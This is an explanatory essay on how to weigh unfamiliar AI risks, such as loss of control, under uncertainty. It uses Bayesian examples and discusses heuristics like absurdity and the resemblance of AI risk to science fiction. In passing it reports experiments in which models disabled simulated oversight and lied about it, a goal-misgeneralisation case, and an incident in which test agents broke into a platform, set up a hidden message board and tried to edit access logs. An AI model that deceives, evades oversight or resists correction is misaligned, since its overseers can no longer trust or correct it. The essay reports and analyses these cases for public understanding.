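# How to decide which unfamiliar AI risks to take seriously under uncertainty

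## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have warned for decades that machines more capable than people might escape human control, and some think human extinction could follow. Nobody has ever seen a harm of that kind. Many people first met the idea in a film, and plenty of them reject it for that reason. Anyone who has to respond to such a warning, whether as a voter, a minister or an engineer, needs to know whether its strangeness is a good reason to dismiss it and, if not, what test to use instead.

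The dispute became front-page political news in September 2026, after a young researcher named Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The claim was old, as Ball points out in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026); the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a book on the subject in 2014. But the reaction was bigger this time. President Trump told a technology conference that fears of an AI takeover are a "hoax", according to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026). In a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Will be bigger than internet*, he called the idea "even wilder" than the "Global Warming Scam".

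The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) calls Anthropic's own warning to investors a "science-fictional claim". It cites Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who regards forecasts of extinction as "prophecies" because they all rest on untestable assumptions. Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), in Jacobin, contrasts a "potential" catastrophe "sometime down the road" with the damage he sees AI doing now. The security specialist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders made a similar complaint in Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023), writing that talk of extinction "sounds like science fiction" and pulls attention away from biased policing and hiring software.

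Only some of this criticism depends on the risks seeming strange. Ball mainly objects that the AI industry has imposed its own story on the public, which would still be an objection if the story sounded ordinary. Marcetic's objection is about priorities. Vermeer's is about testing, and would also apply to an ordinary forecast that nobody could check.

*Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the standard reply to the charge of science fiction. Machines have always been unintelligent tools, so a world with machines smarter than people would differ from any that people have lived in, and even an accurate description of it would sound odd today. Yudkowsky and Soares's example is the atomic bomb. H. G. Wells described a nuclear weapon in a 1914 novel, though he wrongly imagined that it would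 burn for days, and in 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt about a real one. Roosevelt might have thrown the letter away if he had known the idea only from Wells.

The Roosevelt story is a good example of a warning that sounded like fiction and was right, but it was hand-picked, so it doesn't show how often such warnings are right. Wells's bomb became real, but there is still no sign of the teleportation or antigravity that a contributor to the discussion of *Current AI harms are also sci-fi* offers as counterexamples.

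### The argument that people most often dismiss

The dispute centres on a warning about loss of control, in which AI systems act against their overseers' intent and nobody can correct them. Developers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback rather than writing their behaviour by hand, and training can leave a system with aims that its developers never intended. A system is more likely to achieve almost any aim if nobody switches it off or changes the aim, so a sufficiently capable system with the wrong aim may conceal the mismatch and resist correction. If people have by then connected such systems to networks, money and infrastructure, they may be unable to regain control.

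Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, locate the existential risk from AI in the decision to deploy something more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, when its behaviour is hard to predict and the decision may be hard to reverse. They write that the risk "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness". They credit the mathematician Norbert Wiener with stating the problem clearly in 1960.

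The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, names three conditions for loss of control. AI systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must be inclined to use their capabilities that way, and people must deploy them where they have the access to do harm. Laboratory experiments provide some evidence on the first two. In one, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned an aim that matched the intended one only during training. In another, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. These are small demonstrations in artificial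 settings. Bengio and colleagues concluded, on evidence published before December 2025, that current systems could not yet cause loss of control, and they found experts badly divided over whether later ones would.

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, reduces the case for catastrophe to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then lists four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers may stop progress before AI becomes extremely powerful, humanity may ban the research, the systems may have goals that leave people unharmed, or people may be able to reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Any one of these is enough for survival, but each has its own difficulty. A ban, for instance, would need worldwide agreement even though every competitor would gain by continuing the research. The paper adds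 that someone who calls the story of destruction speculative is usually relying on one of these survival stories, which may be just as speculative. That seems fair, but it shows only that both kinds of story may be speculative. Doubts about each survival story individually do not establish that all four will fail.

Loss of control is also distinct from extinction, so a reader can accept the first and doubt the second. Vermeer and his RAND colleagues examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate climate manipulation as routes to extinction. According to the Los Angeles Times, they granted that the threat "cannot be ruled out" but found that all three routes require human action and that anyone who tried them would face "significant constraints".

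Two other proposed risks get much the same reception. Gradual disempowerment is the possibility that people lose influence little by little as AI takes over economic and political roles, without any system rebelling. AI-assisted seizure of power is the possibility that a small group uses AI to take control of one or more states. It is a more specific form of the worry in HotHardware's *Trump Roasts NVIDIA CEO On Stage, Says AI Doom Is A Hoax* that one nation, group or person might use superintelligent AI to gain an unfair advantage. Neither risk depends on an AI system having unintended aims, so refuting the loss-of-control argument would not rule out either one. In practice, people may still dismiss them together. Carlini, in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, reports that many reasonable researchers he talks to hear the extinction argument, think of dystopian fiction, and write off other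 AI risks that to him sound nothing like it.

### Belief, evidence and the two ways of being wrong

Credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the oven is still on has a credence of 0.1 in that claim. A prior is a person's credence before taking a particular piece of evidence into account.

Take a smoke detector, with invented numbers. Suppose a household has a fire on one night in 10,000. That is the prior for tonight. The detector sounds on 95% of nights with a fire and on 1% of nights without one, when somebody burns toast or the battery fades. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, so here it is 0.95 divided by 0.01, or 95. To update on the alarm, multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio:

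$$\frac{1}{9999}\times 95\approx\frac{1}{105}$$

Strong evidence for something very improbable can still leave it improbable. The alarm has made a fire nearly a hundred times more probable, but the odds are still about 105 to 1 against.

Whether the household should get out of bed depends on the expected value of each choice, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If an unattended fire would cost £300,000, then staying in bed has an expected cost of about £2,800. Getting up costs perhaps £50 in lost sleep and irritation, and we assume it would allow the household to catch any fire in time. The household should therefore get up, even though toast almost certainly set off the alarm.

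Much of the public argument about AI is implicitly about likelihood ratios. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Los Angeles Times columnist attributes the break-in to human decisions, because OpenAI had deliberately disabled the safeguards that would have prevented it. On that reading, the incident would be about as likely whether or not the loss-of-control argument is sound, so the ratio is close to 1 and the incident is poor evidence. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* treats the same incident as a glimpse of what the worried researchers have in mind, which implies a ratio well above 1. The missing safeguards explain why nothing stopped the agents, but they explain less well why, as HotHardware reports, some 1,200 agents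 that were supposed to be isolated set up a hidden message board, or why they tried to edit access logs. A ratio somewhat above 1 seems right, though nobody has a principled way to say how far above.

There are two mistakes to make with an alarm. A false alarm is a warning that people act on although the hazard was not real: the household stands in the garden at three in the morning and there is no fire. A missed hazard is a real hazard that people dismissed or ignored: they took the battery out last week because of the toast. Reducing one usually increases the other. Suppose the household could buy a duller detector that sounds on only 0.1% of nights without a fire, but also on only 70% of nights with one. Over 10,000 nights, with the one fire those nights bring on average:

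| | Original detector | Duller detector |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 100 | 10 |
| Chance of missing the fire | 5% | 30% |
| Expected cost at £50 per false alarm | £20,000 | £90,500 |
| Expected cost at £1,000 per false alarm | £115,000 | £100,000 |

The more sensitive detector is much better when false alarms cost little. If each false alarm costs £1,000, the less sensitive one is better, even though the risk of fire is the same. People who urge precaution about AI tend to focus on missed hazards, while sceptics focus on the harm done by false alarms. Either side can be right, depending on how likely each kind of error is and how much harm it does.

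The household has numbers because smoke detectors have a track record. Now suppose the previous owner left an unlabelled device in the loft, and one evening it starts to beep. It might detect gas or damp, or it might be a child's toy. Nobody knows how often it beeps for no reason. This is Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which no well-founded probability is available. Big Technology puts the extinction risk from AI in this category, calling it "completely unquantifiable" and researchers' percentages for it guesswork. If that is correct, a confident zero is as unjustified as a confident 10%. Big Technology accepts this, adding that it would be unwise to discount the fears completely.

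### Examining, believing and acting

"Taking a risk seriously" can mean deciding to spend time examining the grounds for a warning before judging it, deciding how strongly to believe it, or choosing what to do about it. These are separate decisions, but people often treat them as one. They assume that anyone who wants a warning investigated must believe it, and that anyone who believes it must want the most drastic remedy.

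A plumber tells a homeowner that the old water tank in her loft could fall through the bedroom ceiling this winter. She has never heard of this happening, and it sounds absurd to her. Suppose she gives it a credence of 0.02. A collapse would cause £40,000 of damage, a new tank costs £2,000, and a surveyor could find out for certain whether the tank will fall for £80. Doing nothing has an expected cost of £800, and replacing the tank at once costs £2,000. Paying for the inspection, and replacing the tank only if the surveyor condemns it, has an expected cost of £120. So she should investigate the warning while still thinking it is probably wrong, and leave the tank in place for now. She should also move the bed tonight, because that is free and the £40,000 doesn't include harm to anyone sleeping under the tank.

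The same separation appears in the AI dispute. Carlini describes colleagues who stop before the first decision, because the sound of one argument has put them off examining others. Schneier and Sanders say people should not dismiss the "Hollywood nightmare scenarios" out of hand, but they want action to concentrate on harms already under way. They also cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects the dangers to arrive slowly enough for people to change course. His claim is about when to act, and someone with a fairly high credence in the danger could agree with it.

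Politicians' beliefs about AI risk do not always determine the policies they support. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a ban on developing superintelligent systems, even though he acknowledges that the critics might be right and AI might develop safely, according to International Business Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said he was "incredibly worried" about human extinction, according to LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*, but argued in the same answer that Britain should itself be building more of the technology.

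## Unfamiliar, unprecedented, absurd-sounding, speculative and improbable

Someone who calls a warning about AI "far-fetched" could mean that the harm is unlikely, but they could also mean that it is unfamiliar, unprecedented, absurd-sounding or speculative.

An unfamiliar risk is a possible harm of a kind the hearer has not met before, so the same risk can be unfamiliar to a minister and familiar to her scientific adviser. An unprecedented risk is a possible harm of a kind that has never happened. A risk sounds absurd when it clashes with the hearer's sense of how the world works. It is speculative when nobody knows whether its true probability is above zero, and improbable when the available evidence supports only a low credence.

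These properties often occur together, but each can occur without the others. Lightning is a familiar risk that sounds sensible and has killed many people, but it is very unlikely to kill any particular person this year. Lead paint in an old house is a speculative risk, because a test could show that there is no lead, yet it is a common worry and quite likely. Few people know that wood pellets stored in a cellar can give off enough carbon monoxide to kill, though the risk doesn't sound absurd. In August 1986, Lake Nyos in Cameroon released a cloud of carbon dioxide that suffocated about 1,700 people, which sounds absurd but happened. If people ever settle on Mars, the first death there would be unprecedented, but it is close to certain.

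Four other cases come closer to the dispute about AI:

| | Unfamiliar | Unprecedented | Sounds absurd | Speculative | Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid impact this century | No | In recorded history | No | Yes | Yes |
| Convincing fake video of a real person | No longer | No longer | No longer | No | No |
| Perpetual-motion machine | No | Yes | To people who know some physics | No | Impossible |
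| Loss of control of AI | To many people | Yes | To many people | Yes | Disputed |

Nobody has recorded a very large asteroid hitting the Earth, but astronomers can still estimate how often to expect one. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter of computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, explains the method. Small impacts are common enough to count, and larger ones become rarer in a regular way. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a century astronomers count 1,000 impacts of a certain energy, 100 that are ten times as energetic and 10 that are a hundred times as energetic. If the pattern holds, an impact ten thousand times as energetic should happen about once in a thousand years. Astronomers can also learn about the rate without waiting for an impact, for instance by counting asteroids through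 telescopes. According to *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an analyst's initial beliefs no longer matter once there is enough evidence of this kind.

In the 1987 film *The Running Man*, a television network pastes the hero's face onto another man to broadcast his death, which was a far-fetched plot device at the time. In 2024, fraudsters used a video call full of fake colleagues to take about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. Both rely on much the same idea, which audiences have since got used to.

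Perpetual motion, by contrast, is familiar but improbable. Inventors have drawn such machines for centuries and anyone can picture a wheel that turns for ever, but a machine that produced energy from nothing would break a basic law of physics. No law of physics rules out loss of control, but there is also no record of smaller cases that anyone can extrapolate with confidence, as there is for asteroids.

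### What makes a risk speculative

The definition of a speculative risk comes from a 2025 essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, that Narayanan and Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to become important over decades, as electricity did, and think people can keep control of it without drastic measures. The essay gives the example of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. YR4 was already either on course or not, so the 2% reflected the limits of the measurements, and better measurements then resolved it. By contrast, if an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, most of the uncertainty is about events that haven't happened yet, and further observation probably won't remove it.

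Narayanan and Kapoor call the uncertainty about YR4 epistemic and the uncertainty about nuclear war stochastic, meaning random. A risk is speculative if there is epistemic uncertainty about whether it is zero. By this definition, YR4 was a speculative risk, but nuclear war is not.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system with the wrong aims causes a disaster, as by far the most speculative risk they discuss. Their example is the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary system that seizes the world's resources because its only goal is to make paperclips. They doubt that anyone would give such a system the chance. They argue that if a robot robbed a shop because somebody had asked it to fetch paperclips quickly, its owners would shut it down, and that organisations hand over important decisions only to systems that have behaved well with less important ones.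 A system might still behave well under testing and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem that testing and monitoring can manage. These are assumptions about how AI systems and their owners behave, and research can check at least some of them.

The distinction matters because two risks with the same probability can require different responses. Suppose a town faces two threats, each with a 2% chance of doing £1 million of damage, and can protect itself against either for £15,000. One is a freak storm, and the other is a boulder above the high street that may be loose. The expected damage from each is £20,000, so protection is worth buying against both. But although no survey can establish whether the storm will come, a geologist could find out for certain whether the boulder is loose.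 If the town asks her first, there is only a 2% chance that it will need to buy protection against the boulder, which cuts the expected cost of that protection from £15,000 to £300. The town should therefore be willing to pay her up to £14,700.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not make this calculation for AI because they think nobody has a usable probability to put into it. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, AI as Normal Technology, argues that there is no set of similar past events and no reliable model from which to estimate one. This objection is different from calling the risk speculative, since YR4 was speculative too and astronomers had a good probability for it. The essay advises governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in its own right, and meanwhile to prefer measures that stay useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

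Other sceptics use the word differently. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that the futures in them can be neither proven nor disproven, only judged more or less plausible. That seems true of the complete story, in which a future system that nobody has built defeats everyone, but it is less true of the premises. If the premises were untestable too, research could not settle anything and Narayanan and Kapoor's advice would be pointless. But researchers can test whether training gives systems unintended aims, and some of the experiments in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* did that on a small scale.

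### Whether speculative risks need their own category

The main objection comes from *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to start improving itself and then advance very fast, all within two to ten years. The group considers the category of speculative risk incoherent, and thinks relying on it would be a mistake even if it were coherent.

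The charge of incoherence concerns nuclear war, which is supposed to be the non-speculative case even though estimates of its probability also vary widely. The middle half of forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus put the probability of a nuclear war before 2050 between 16% and 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters in another exercise differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. An all-knowing observer would give either a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe a probability of 0% or 100%, but everyone else has to argue about base rates and how far to adjust them.

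The argument about an all-knowing observer would also erase the useful difference between a coin that nobody has tossed and one that has landed under somebody's hand. Such an observer could call both, but the rest of us can check only the second, by lifting the hand. Still, the AI Futures Project is right that AI and nuclear war differ by degree. Some facts that bear on nuclear war can be discovered now, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, and part of the uncertainty about AI is about what people will choose to build and deploy, which no experiment can settle today. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise call the lack of a good past comparison for AI a matter of degree. The distinction then becomes a practical question of how far research could reduce the uncertainty before somebody has to decide.

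The second objection draws on COVID-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new virus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its spread in Wuhan to a pandemic. "Base-raters" replied that very bad outcomes are rare and that the extrapolation needed assumptions nobody had proven. The growthers were right. The AI Futures Project thinks any argument that treats great uncertainty about a danger as certainty of safety repeats the base-raters' error. It acknowledges that it picked a warning that came true and could have picked a false alarm, such as the Halley's Comet scare of 1910. It also acknowledges that Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly tell governments to neglect speculative risks, and that it is interpreting them that way.

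That reading is hard to reconcile with what Narayanan and Kapoor have said since. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they declined to answer the critique point by point because they thought it mostly didn't address their actual argument. But in November 2025 members of both camps signed a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give any of them enough power to cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor evidently think some speculative risks are worth guarding against.

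### Absurdity and silliness

The absurdity heuristic is the habit of judging a claim false because it sounds absurd, without examining its grounds. Yudkowsky described it in 2007 and suggested that it mirrors the better-known representativeness heuristic, the habit of thinking something likely because it resembles what one expects. People rightly reject a story about an egg unscrambling itself at once, because it resembles nothing they have experienced. According to LessWrong's *absurdity heuristic*, the habit is normally very useful for detecting nonsense.

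Yudkowsky listed three situations in which the absurdity heuristic, rejecting claims because they sound absurd, misleads. First, people sometimes know a deeper rule that should override appearances. Nearly everything falls when released, but a simple calculation shows that a helium balloon will rise. Second, people sometimes dismiss good abstract evidence, such as a body of studies, because its conclusion sounds wrong. Third, the surface pattern sometimes changes over the period in question, as it usually does over fifty years of technology, though laws such as the conservation of energy do not. Warnings about AI fit this third situation best.

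Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* imagines a man who hears about evolution and decides that monkeys turning into people is too absurd to think about any further. He is wrong, but everyone has to stop thinking about most claims at some point. One answer is that other people will challenge him, which the post calls "a coward's way out" because it means hoping that others are less lazy. Yudkowsky's list helps only in part, because the man would first have to suspect that he was in one of the three situations, and people use the absurdity heuristic to avoid that kind of effort.

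Anders Sandberg, a researcher on existential risk, described a broader habit on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, after newspapers had illustrated a new Cambridge project on threats to human survival with red-eyed robots. He calls it the silliness heuristic. People glance at the surface of a message, decide that it is silly, and drop it. Sandberg distinguishes four sorts of silliness:

- Epistemic silliness: the message seems obviously false, offends common sense, starts from a very low prior or lacks credible experts.
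- Practical silliness: nothing would change for the listener whether the message were true or false.
- Social silliness: the message is associated with low-status people or ideas, so considering it would make the listener look foolish.
- Political silliness: the idea has few supporters, offends something the listener's community holds sacred, or could harm that community if people discussed it.

Epistemic silliness is the only kind that bears much on whether a claim is true, and Sandberg thinks that even there people usually match patterns rather than make an estimate. Practical silliness can be a good reason to spend time on something else. A dairy farmer with no say over AI policy need not study an AI risk, but that doesn't give him grounds for calling it false. Social and political silliness are mostly reasons not to bring up the risk around other people.

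Ideas also start to look silly when they are linked to a silly one, which would explain why Carlini's colleagues write off unrelated AI risks.

Sandberg says most people would gladly pay for more astronomy if experts gave very different estimates of the chance that a nearby asteroid would hit the Earth, but would refuse to fund a study of the global risk from summoning demons. He accepts both reactions, but thinks many people treat AI risk like the risk from demons. Expert disagreement about AI ought to make them hesitate, but most of them have already dismissed the subject and will not check what any expert thinks.

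His remedy is to scale the effort put into checking a claim with how probable it seems beforehand, how much it would matter if true, and how much later work the answer would save. The listener still has to estimate that probability before checking anything, so first impressions keep some influence, but they no longer decide the matter alone when the possible harm is enormous. Sandberg also considers giving research a dull name, such as "reducing the risk of intelligence excursions", but notes that nobody would then care about the results.

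### How people react to hazards they do not know

Psychologists have found people neglecting unfamiliar hazards and also fearing them too much.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1973) asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, because it is easier to think of words that begin with K than of words with K in third place. Tversky and Kahneman used the term "availability heuristic" for judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. If people judge dangers the same way, they will underrate a hazard when they can't recall an example of it.

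Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) compared people who read about a gamble with people who learned about it by trying it. In one problem, participants chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss. The others saw only two buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked to see its outcomes before choosing. Only 28% of them accepted the certain loss. They typically pressed each button seven or eight times. Someone who tries a 10% risk seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing it happen, so many of them took the gamble because it had looked safe.

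Research on risk perception suggests the opposite. Paul Slovic (1987) reported surveys in which American students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. When he and his colleagues analysed ratings of 81 hazards, two dimensions explained most of the variation. The first was dread, or how uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal a hazard seemed. The second was how new, unobservable and unknown to science it seemed. Dread predicted perceived risk much better than novelty did, although this work is often cited as showing that people fear the unknown. Loss of control of AI would presumably score high on both dimensions.

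Hyunjin Song and Norbert Schwarz (2009) invented names for food additives and asked students to rate how harmful each one was on a seven-point scale. Names that were hard to pronounce, such as Hnegripitrom, averaged about 4.1, and easy ones, such as Magnalroxate, about 3.7. Song and Schwarz concluded that when a name is hard to read, people assume the substance is unfamiliar and therefore risky. The difference was small and may depend on the particular names, since Štěpán Bahník and Marek Vranka (2017) could not reproduce it reliably with new ones.

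These results can be reconciled. Hertwig's participants neglected a rare loss that they had never seen, but not one that had been described to them. Slovic's respondents were likewise reacting to named hazards on a list. So people may give an unfamiliar danger too little attention until somebody mentions it, and too much afterwards. AI exposes people to both influences, because they hear vivid descriptions of extinction and many of them also use a chatbot every day without anything terrible happening, which is a lot like pressing the safe-looking button. None of these studies was about AI or extinction. Either side could cite an experiment to dismiss the other's view as a bias, which is a good reason not to argue that way.

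### Resemblance to science fiction

A contributor to the discussion of *Current AI harms are also sci-fi* doubts that anyone really argues that AI takeover won't happen just because it appears in films, and offers a better version of the objection. In this version, people have so far encountered AI takeover only in fiction, and it could happen only if other fictional things, such as nanotechnology, became real first. The argument concludes that someone who feels threatened by it now has probably mistaken fiction for a guide to the future.

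That criticism is fair to make of anyone who got the belief from a film, but it does not apply to someone who got it from an argument about training and incentives. The critic would also have to defend the claim that other fictional inventions must come first. Inventions that first appear in fiction can become real, as the atomic bomb did after H. G. Wells wrote about one.

Screenwriters choose disasters for their drama and have filmed many real and imaginary dangers, so the likelihood ratio for a danger appearing in a film must be close to 1. Seeing it in a film should leave a viewer's credence that the danger is real roughly unchanged.

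In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) argues that science fiction can supply metaphors but not valid foresight, because its writers produce drama for popular consumption. He is criticising people who worry about superintelligent machines, but the argument applies equally to people who dismiss the worry because it resembles a film plot. He also points out that generations of engineers have taken ideas from novels, so writing about some inventions could make them slightly more likely.

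Films do more harm by fixing in people's minds the details of how AI would go wrong. Their robots tend to become conscious and turn on their makers. A considerable share of the academic papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed also describe uncontrollable AI in terms of consciousness, sentience or similar mental states. The argument for loss of control requires only a capable system with an unintended aim, whether or not it has such mental states. Showing that machines cannot be conscious would therefore refute the films' story but not this argument. People frightened by the films have not yet heard the argument either.

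In the Asterisk statement, both the worried and the unworried expect that things which once seemed like science fiction will soon be possible, so the label "science fiction" does not separate the two camps. Forecasters have not obviously done better than novelists at predicting which of these things will happen. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor noted in AI as Normal Technology that AI's widely predicted manipulation of elections had not materialised, while the popularity of AI companions had surprised most observers. The 2013 film *Her* had shown a man falling in love with his operating system, but nobody at the time had a way to tell that its prediction deserved more attention than those of other films.

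## Whether unfamiliarity is evidence against a risk

People who reject a warning about AI because it sounds strange rarely spell out their reasoning. A careful version would go like this:

1. Most strange-sounding warnings are false.
2. This warning sounds strange.
3. Checking it would cost more than it is worth, or nobody could check it reliably.
4. So it is best to reject it.

Nearly everyone reasons this way about chain emails and the man with a placard outside the station, and reaches the right answer. Without the third step, the first two are a reason to doubt the warning but not to stop looking into it.

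### The case for trusting a first impression

Even giving an argument a hearing takes time, as the AI researcher David Krueger points out in *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). People therefore need quick rules for deciding what to ignore. He lists eight that usually work and that count against AI takeover at first glance:

- Only outsiders are worried, not experts.
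- Doomsayers have greeted every new technology, and the world got better.
- Nobody can explain concretely how the harm would happen.
- The idea comes from science fiction.
- No test could show that it is false.
- The prediction is too extreme, and reality tends to be duller.
- It clashes with experience, because the AI systems a researcher trains are stupid.
- It is too far off for anyone to foresee the specific problems.

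Krueger wrote the list from the viewpoint of someone who barely knows the arguments, and he thinks many of these reactions rest on misunderstandings. A senior safety researcher who read it complained that some items were straw men. That seems right about the first item, since experts had already voiced concern, and about the fourth as a historical claim, since the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 about machines exterminating the human race. The other six are harder to dismiss.

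Failing eight rules counts less against a warning than eight independent failures would, because several of the rules (no test, no experience, too extreme, too far off) largely restate that the harm lies in the future and has never happened. Suppose somebody starts with a credence of 5% in a warning, and each failure is 0.8 times as likely for a true warning as for a false one. If the eight failures were independent, her credence would drop to 0.9%. If they amount to only two separate pieces of evidence, it drops to 3.3%.

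The rule about doomsayers has a statistical version. What people produce and consume has grown for some 12,000 years, through plagues and wars, and extinction would break that trend. The trend is evidence against extinction, but it is weaker than it looks because nobody could survive to see it end that way. AI also has a history of overexcitement. Grba notes that its researchers have made bold predictions since the field began, and he blames vague core concepts and the temptation to exploit the excitement. That history is a reason to distrust confident timetables for both doom and utopia.

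The software developer Maciej Cegłowski defended judging an idea by its outward signs in a talk published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He asks his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour's conversation, their case seems irrefutable. Someone who takes what Cegłowski calls the inside view judges the arguments on their merits and joins up, while someone who takes the outside view notices the visitors' robes, remote compound and habit of speaking in unison, and shuts the door. Cegłowski sees similar signs among people who worry about superintelligent machines, including a promise of immortality, a computer with the attributes of God, great urgency and a need for money. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) retold the talk approvingly.

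Some of these signs bear on whether the warning is true. If people would gain money or status from a warning whether or not it was true, the fact that they give it is only weak evidence that it is true. Cegłowski also asks what kind of person the belief turns you into, which is not evidence either way, because a true belief can make people insufferable too. He spends much of the talk on the inside view, arguing for instance that Stephen Hawking's intelligence would not have helped him talk a cat into a carrier. The outward signs have also changed since 2016. Governments have nominated advisers to an international report that treats loss of control as an open scientific question, and anyone who relied on appearances in 2016 should take that change into account.

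Scott Alexander gives a more general reason to distrust good arguments in Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he found Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history completely convincing. The rebuttals then convinced him just as thoroughly, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth when he noticed that other cranks were almost as persuasive and that they contradicted one another. Noah's flood, for example, could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that if false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, a convincing argument is no evidence either way and he should keep his prior. He applies this rule to subjects he knows little about where deceptive arguments are notoriously common, but thinks most people should apply it far more widely.

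He overstates this a little when he says he would then refuse to admit any possibility that the other person is right, since someone who keeps a prior of 1% still thinks there is a 1% chance that they are.

The arguments people hear are a biased sample. Religious apologists have spent centuries preparing answers to objections, and few people work full-time on the opposite case, so a fair-minded reader may find the apologists better prepared whether or not they are right. The same could happen with AI. A neuroscientist who thinks the extinction argument is nonsense will probably go back to neuroscience, while people who find it compelling may spend years improving it and preparing answers to objections like the neuroscientist's. Winning arguments against newcomers is therefore weak evidence of being right. Their conclusion may still be true, since defenders of evolution are also better prepared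 than most creationists they meet.

### How much strangeness should lower a credence

Suppose that 5% of warnings about new technologies are true. Suppose also that true ones sound strange 80% of the time and false ones 95% of the time. Somebody who hears a strange-sounding warning should then have a credence of

$$\frac{0.05\times 0.80}{0.05\times 0.80+0.95\times 0.95}\approx 4.2\%$$

which is hardly lower than the 5% she started with. Now suppose that true warnings sound strange only 10% of the time and false ones 90% of the time:

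$$\frac{0.05\times 0.10}{0.05\times 0.10+0.95\times 0.90}\approx 0.6\%$$

Strangeness is evidence against the warning in both cases, but it is nearly decisive only in the second. The numbers are invented, so how much strangeness should count in a real case depends on which pair that case more closely resembles.

The second pair fits subjects that the listener knows well. True warnings about household wiring involve frayed cables and overloaded sockets, so a listener can safely dismiss a claim that the kettle is magnetising people. With a new technology, experience is a poorer guide to what a true warning would sound like. In the same Idle Words talk, Cegłowski imagines sending a modern chemistry textbook back to Isaac Newton, who was an alchemist as well as a physicist, though he uses the example to make a different point. Newton would read that people can turn base metals into gold, that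 the gold gives off invisible rays that kill, and that two handfuls of another metal can blow up a city. All of it would sound like mysticism to him.

Cegłowski argues that people now understand minds about as well as alchemists understood matter. If he is right, an accurate description of advanced machine minds would probably sound like mysticism too, and his listeners couldn't judge its truth by how it sounded. The first pair of numbers would then be more accurate for AI, but this wouldn't support the people he criticises, since most of the mystical claims in Newton's day were wrong.

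*Nathan Robinson's Primary Argument Against AI Risk* claims that any prediction about the future will sound like science fiction, which goes further than Yudkowsky and Soares's reply to that charge. The claim is about right for predictions that cover decades of rapid technical change, but it is too strong as a general rule, since next year's inflation forecast won't sound like science fiction.

If 50% of true warnings sound unfamiliar, rather than 80%, and 95% of false ones still do, the chance that an unfamiliar-sounding warning is true falls to 2.7%. Under the original figures, an ordinary-sounding warning has about a 17% chance of being true, because 20% of true warnings sound ordinary and only 5% of false ones do. So it is reasonable to prefer ordinary-sounding warnings, but that doesn't justify dismissing the others.

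It is also easy to count strangeness twice. The first premise is about the share of strange-sounding warnings that are false. Someone who starts from that share has already taken strangeness into account, so she shouldn't lower her credence again because the warning sounds strange.

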